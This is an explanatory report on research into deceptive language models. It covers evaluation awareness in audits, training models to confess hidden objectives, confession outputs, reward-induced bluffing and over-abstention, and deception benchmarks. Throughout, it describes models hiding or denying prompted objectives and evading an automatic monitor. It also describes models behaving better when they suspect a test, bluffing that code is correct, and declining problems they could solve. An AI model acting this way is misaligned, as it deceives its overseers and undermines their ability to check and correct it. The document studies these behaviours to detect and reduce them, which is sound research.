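An aim should affect behavior consistently across situations. If the assistant prefers trials with positive results regardless of their size, and does so more when its developer profits from the drug, its claim to have no stake looks false. Researchers can test this by varying the incentive and comparing the answers. However, a trained habit can be just as consistent. *AI Deception* treats a false belief as a sign of deception when the pattern is reproducible and persists across contexts, but habitual flattery would also meet that standard.

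A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in most runs, researchers have few runs without that suspicion to compare with the rest.

Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools on transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge model scored each one. In 43% of transcripts, the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice or action, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's system card gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The choice might be harmless, such as adding a remark that the situation looks artificial, or it might be a decision to behave better than usual. The 43% figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

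Based on the Mythos 5 incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. Good behavior deserves less weight when the model suspects a test, because the suspicion could explain it.

### Training models to admit things

Developers can also train a model to answer honestly when they question it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations that never mention goals or secrets. In each one, the model answers a school-level factual question, correctly or not, and then says truthfully whether the answer was right.

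The researchers then gave the model tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told it to keep the objective secret. When questioned, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model admitted it almost every time and rarely claimed to have one when it didn't. The F1 score for detecting hidden objectives this way rose from 0 to 0.98. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

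A model trained to admit mistakes about schoolwork also admitted hidden objectives in long tasks. But it pursued those objectives as successfully as before the training and was just as good at evading an automatic monitor. The objectives were written in its prompt, and the model reported them whether or not it had achieved them. The result therefore doesn't show that a model could report an aim that it picked up in training and that no text described.

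OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a confession, a second output in which the model lists the instructions it should have followed and says whether it followed them. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalized in training for admitting a violation. In one example, the model had to alternate between sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It labeled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the word counts wrong, then admitted this in the confession.

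Across tests designed to provoke bad behavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not of violations, and the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke instructions. It would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

OpenAI also trained a model using a weak, easily fooled judge for both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the judge, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happens because telling the truth is easier than inventing a consistent false story. That seems plausible for a miscounted sentence, but it is less certain for a model with an aim that disclosure would defeat. Training doesn't penalize the model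 for confessing, but developers collect confessions to correct what they find, so a confession might lead them to correct that aim.

OpenAI says most missed violations happened because the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. An assistant that prefers positive results but doesn't represent that preference as a bias wouldn't confess to it. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept and says confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

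### The case that fighting fabrication also reduces deception

Companies have a strong commercial incentive to reduce fabrication because customers notice invented court cases and wrong doses. There are several reasons to think this work might also make models less deceptive, which would solve part of the safety problem without separate effort.

A model that must support its claims can make fewer false statements, whatever its motive. The conspiracy experiments described earlier fit this, because an instruction to argue truthfully removed most of the persuasive effect. Citations also make claims easier to check, so a reader is more likely to catch a lie about a documented fact, and a developer can penalize it in training.

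Rewarding a model for admitting ignorance may help in a different way, by teaching it that an unimpressive true answer can be better than an impressive false one. That habit might spread. The best evidence is Li and colleagues' result, in which admissions about simple facts spread to a very different setting. However, they deliberately included false answers in the training data for the model to admit to, and accepted lower accuracy on those questions as a result. Training against fabrication tries to remove false answers, and a model that learned never to make factual mistakes would get no practice in admitting them.

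It is also unclear how much the honest content of such training matters. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned models on several datasets meant to encourage honesty and, as a control, on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples. The control also produced high honesty scores. If almost any normal fine-tuning makes a model more forthcoming, an increase in honesty after factuality training might have little to do with the content of that training.

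### The case against

A reward for factuality scores the text, and the same text can serve different aims. Two copies of an assistant might give the same accurate but one-sided answer about ten trials of a drug, one because its search found only three of them and the other because it favors the drug. A reward for supported claims gives both the same score, so training does not favor the first copy. The reward would also score "I have no stake in the outcome" the same whether it was true or false, because no document could support or refute it.

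*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) says that most earlier work on lying in language models conflates hallucination with intentional deception. The available tests make this difference easy to miss. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks and found that all test fabrication, 18% test omission, and only three touch on misleading framing. A company could therefore report large improvements on standard tests while learning little about whether its model deceives people with true statements.

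Training can even make a model less honest where the checker's reach ends. Bottman and Oblomkov give the example of a model that has to say whether a program contains a bug. It can answer "buggy" and supply an input that makes the program fail, which software can confirm. Or it can answer "correct", which no set of tests can prove. Suppose "correct" always earns b points, a confirmed failure earns r, and the model finds a working example in a share p of its attempts. On a buggy program, the honest attempt earns p × r on average and the bluff earns b, so honesty pays only if

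p × r / b > 1

One of the two code models started with p = 0.735, so the reward for a confirmed failure (r) had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for an unproved "correct" (b). The rule is approximate because p changes during training, but no run that started above the threshold ended with the model bluffing most of the time. When p × r / b was 3, far above the threshold, both code models made a new error, calling about half of the correct programs buggy.

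The same rule applies to "I don't know", which training usually rewards without checking whether it is true. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's tests, a model could solve about 70% of the school mathematics problems it was given. When the reward for abstaining was too high, it learned to decline most problems, including ones it could have solved. It fabricated less, but it also misrepresented its abilities. *TruthRL*'s three-level reward can be rewritten in these terms by adding one point to every score, so that a correct answer scores 2, an abstention 1 and an error 0. The threshold is then p = 0.5, the same break-even confidence as before.

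A model doesn't need an aim to bluff, since "bluffing" here describes the behavior that the reward produced. Rewards for admitting ignorance don't always teach honesty. They teach a model to say "I don't know" when that earns a higher reward, and this matches what the model actually knows only if the developer sets the rewards well.

### What direct tests exist

No published experiment appears to have trained a model for grounding or factuality and then measured whether it became less strategically deceptive than an otherwise identical model. In the closest study, *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct or incorrect answers in narrow subjects. They then used DeceptionBench, which counts a response as deceptive if the reasoning trace agrees with the model's belief but the final answer contradicts it.

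| Fine-tuning data | Deception, all categories | Deception, "strategic" category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 23.3% |
| General instructions | 25.7% | 33.3% |
| Correct code | 24.7% | 23.7% |
| Correct mathematics | 24.0% | 26.7% |
| Correct medical answers | 22.2% | 26.7% |
| Severely wrong medical answers | 34.5% | 35.6% |

Wrong medical answers made the model more deceptive in situations unrelated to medicine. Correct answers lowered the total slightly, but the strategic category did not fall in any row. The percentages fit roughly 45 scenarios in that category, so the rise from 23.3% to 26.7% is about two responses and probably means nothing. The test also relies on the trace as evidence of what the model believed, and a trace can be unfaithful.

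The experiment supports keeping false answers out of training data. In a related test, mixing 1% wrong medical answers into ordinary data lowered the honesty score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by a quarter. But Hu and colleagues didn't test training a model to rely on documents, cite them, or admit when they don't contain the answer, which is different from training it on correct answers.

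Training aimed directly at deception has better evidence behind it. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models to stop deceiving and tested them on 300 MASK questions held out from training. The main version of the method halved how often the models contradicted their beliefs under pressure to play a role, but reduced lies in requested disinformation by only a quarter. Another version also produced low lie rates on one model, but partly because 32% of its traces never ended and about a tenth of its replies answered a question that wasn't asked.

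Researchers could test the commercial argument directly by training copies of one model with an abstention reward, a citation reward, both, or ordinary chat data as a control, and then running MASK on all of them. They would also need tasks in which the model gains something by leaving out a true fact, because a citation reward could reduce the lies that MASK counts without reducing omissions.
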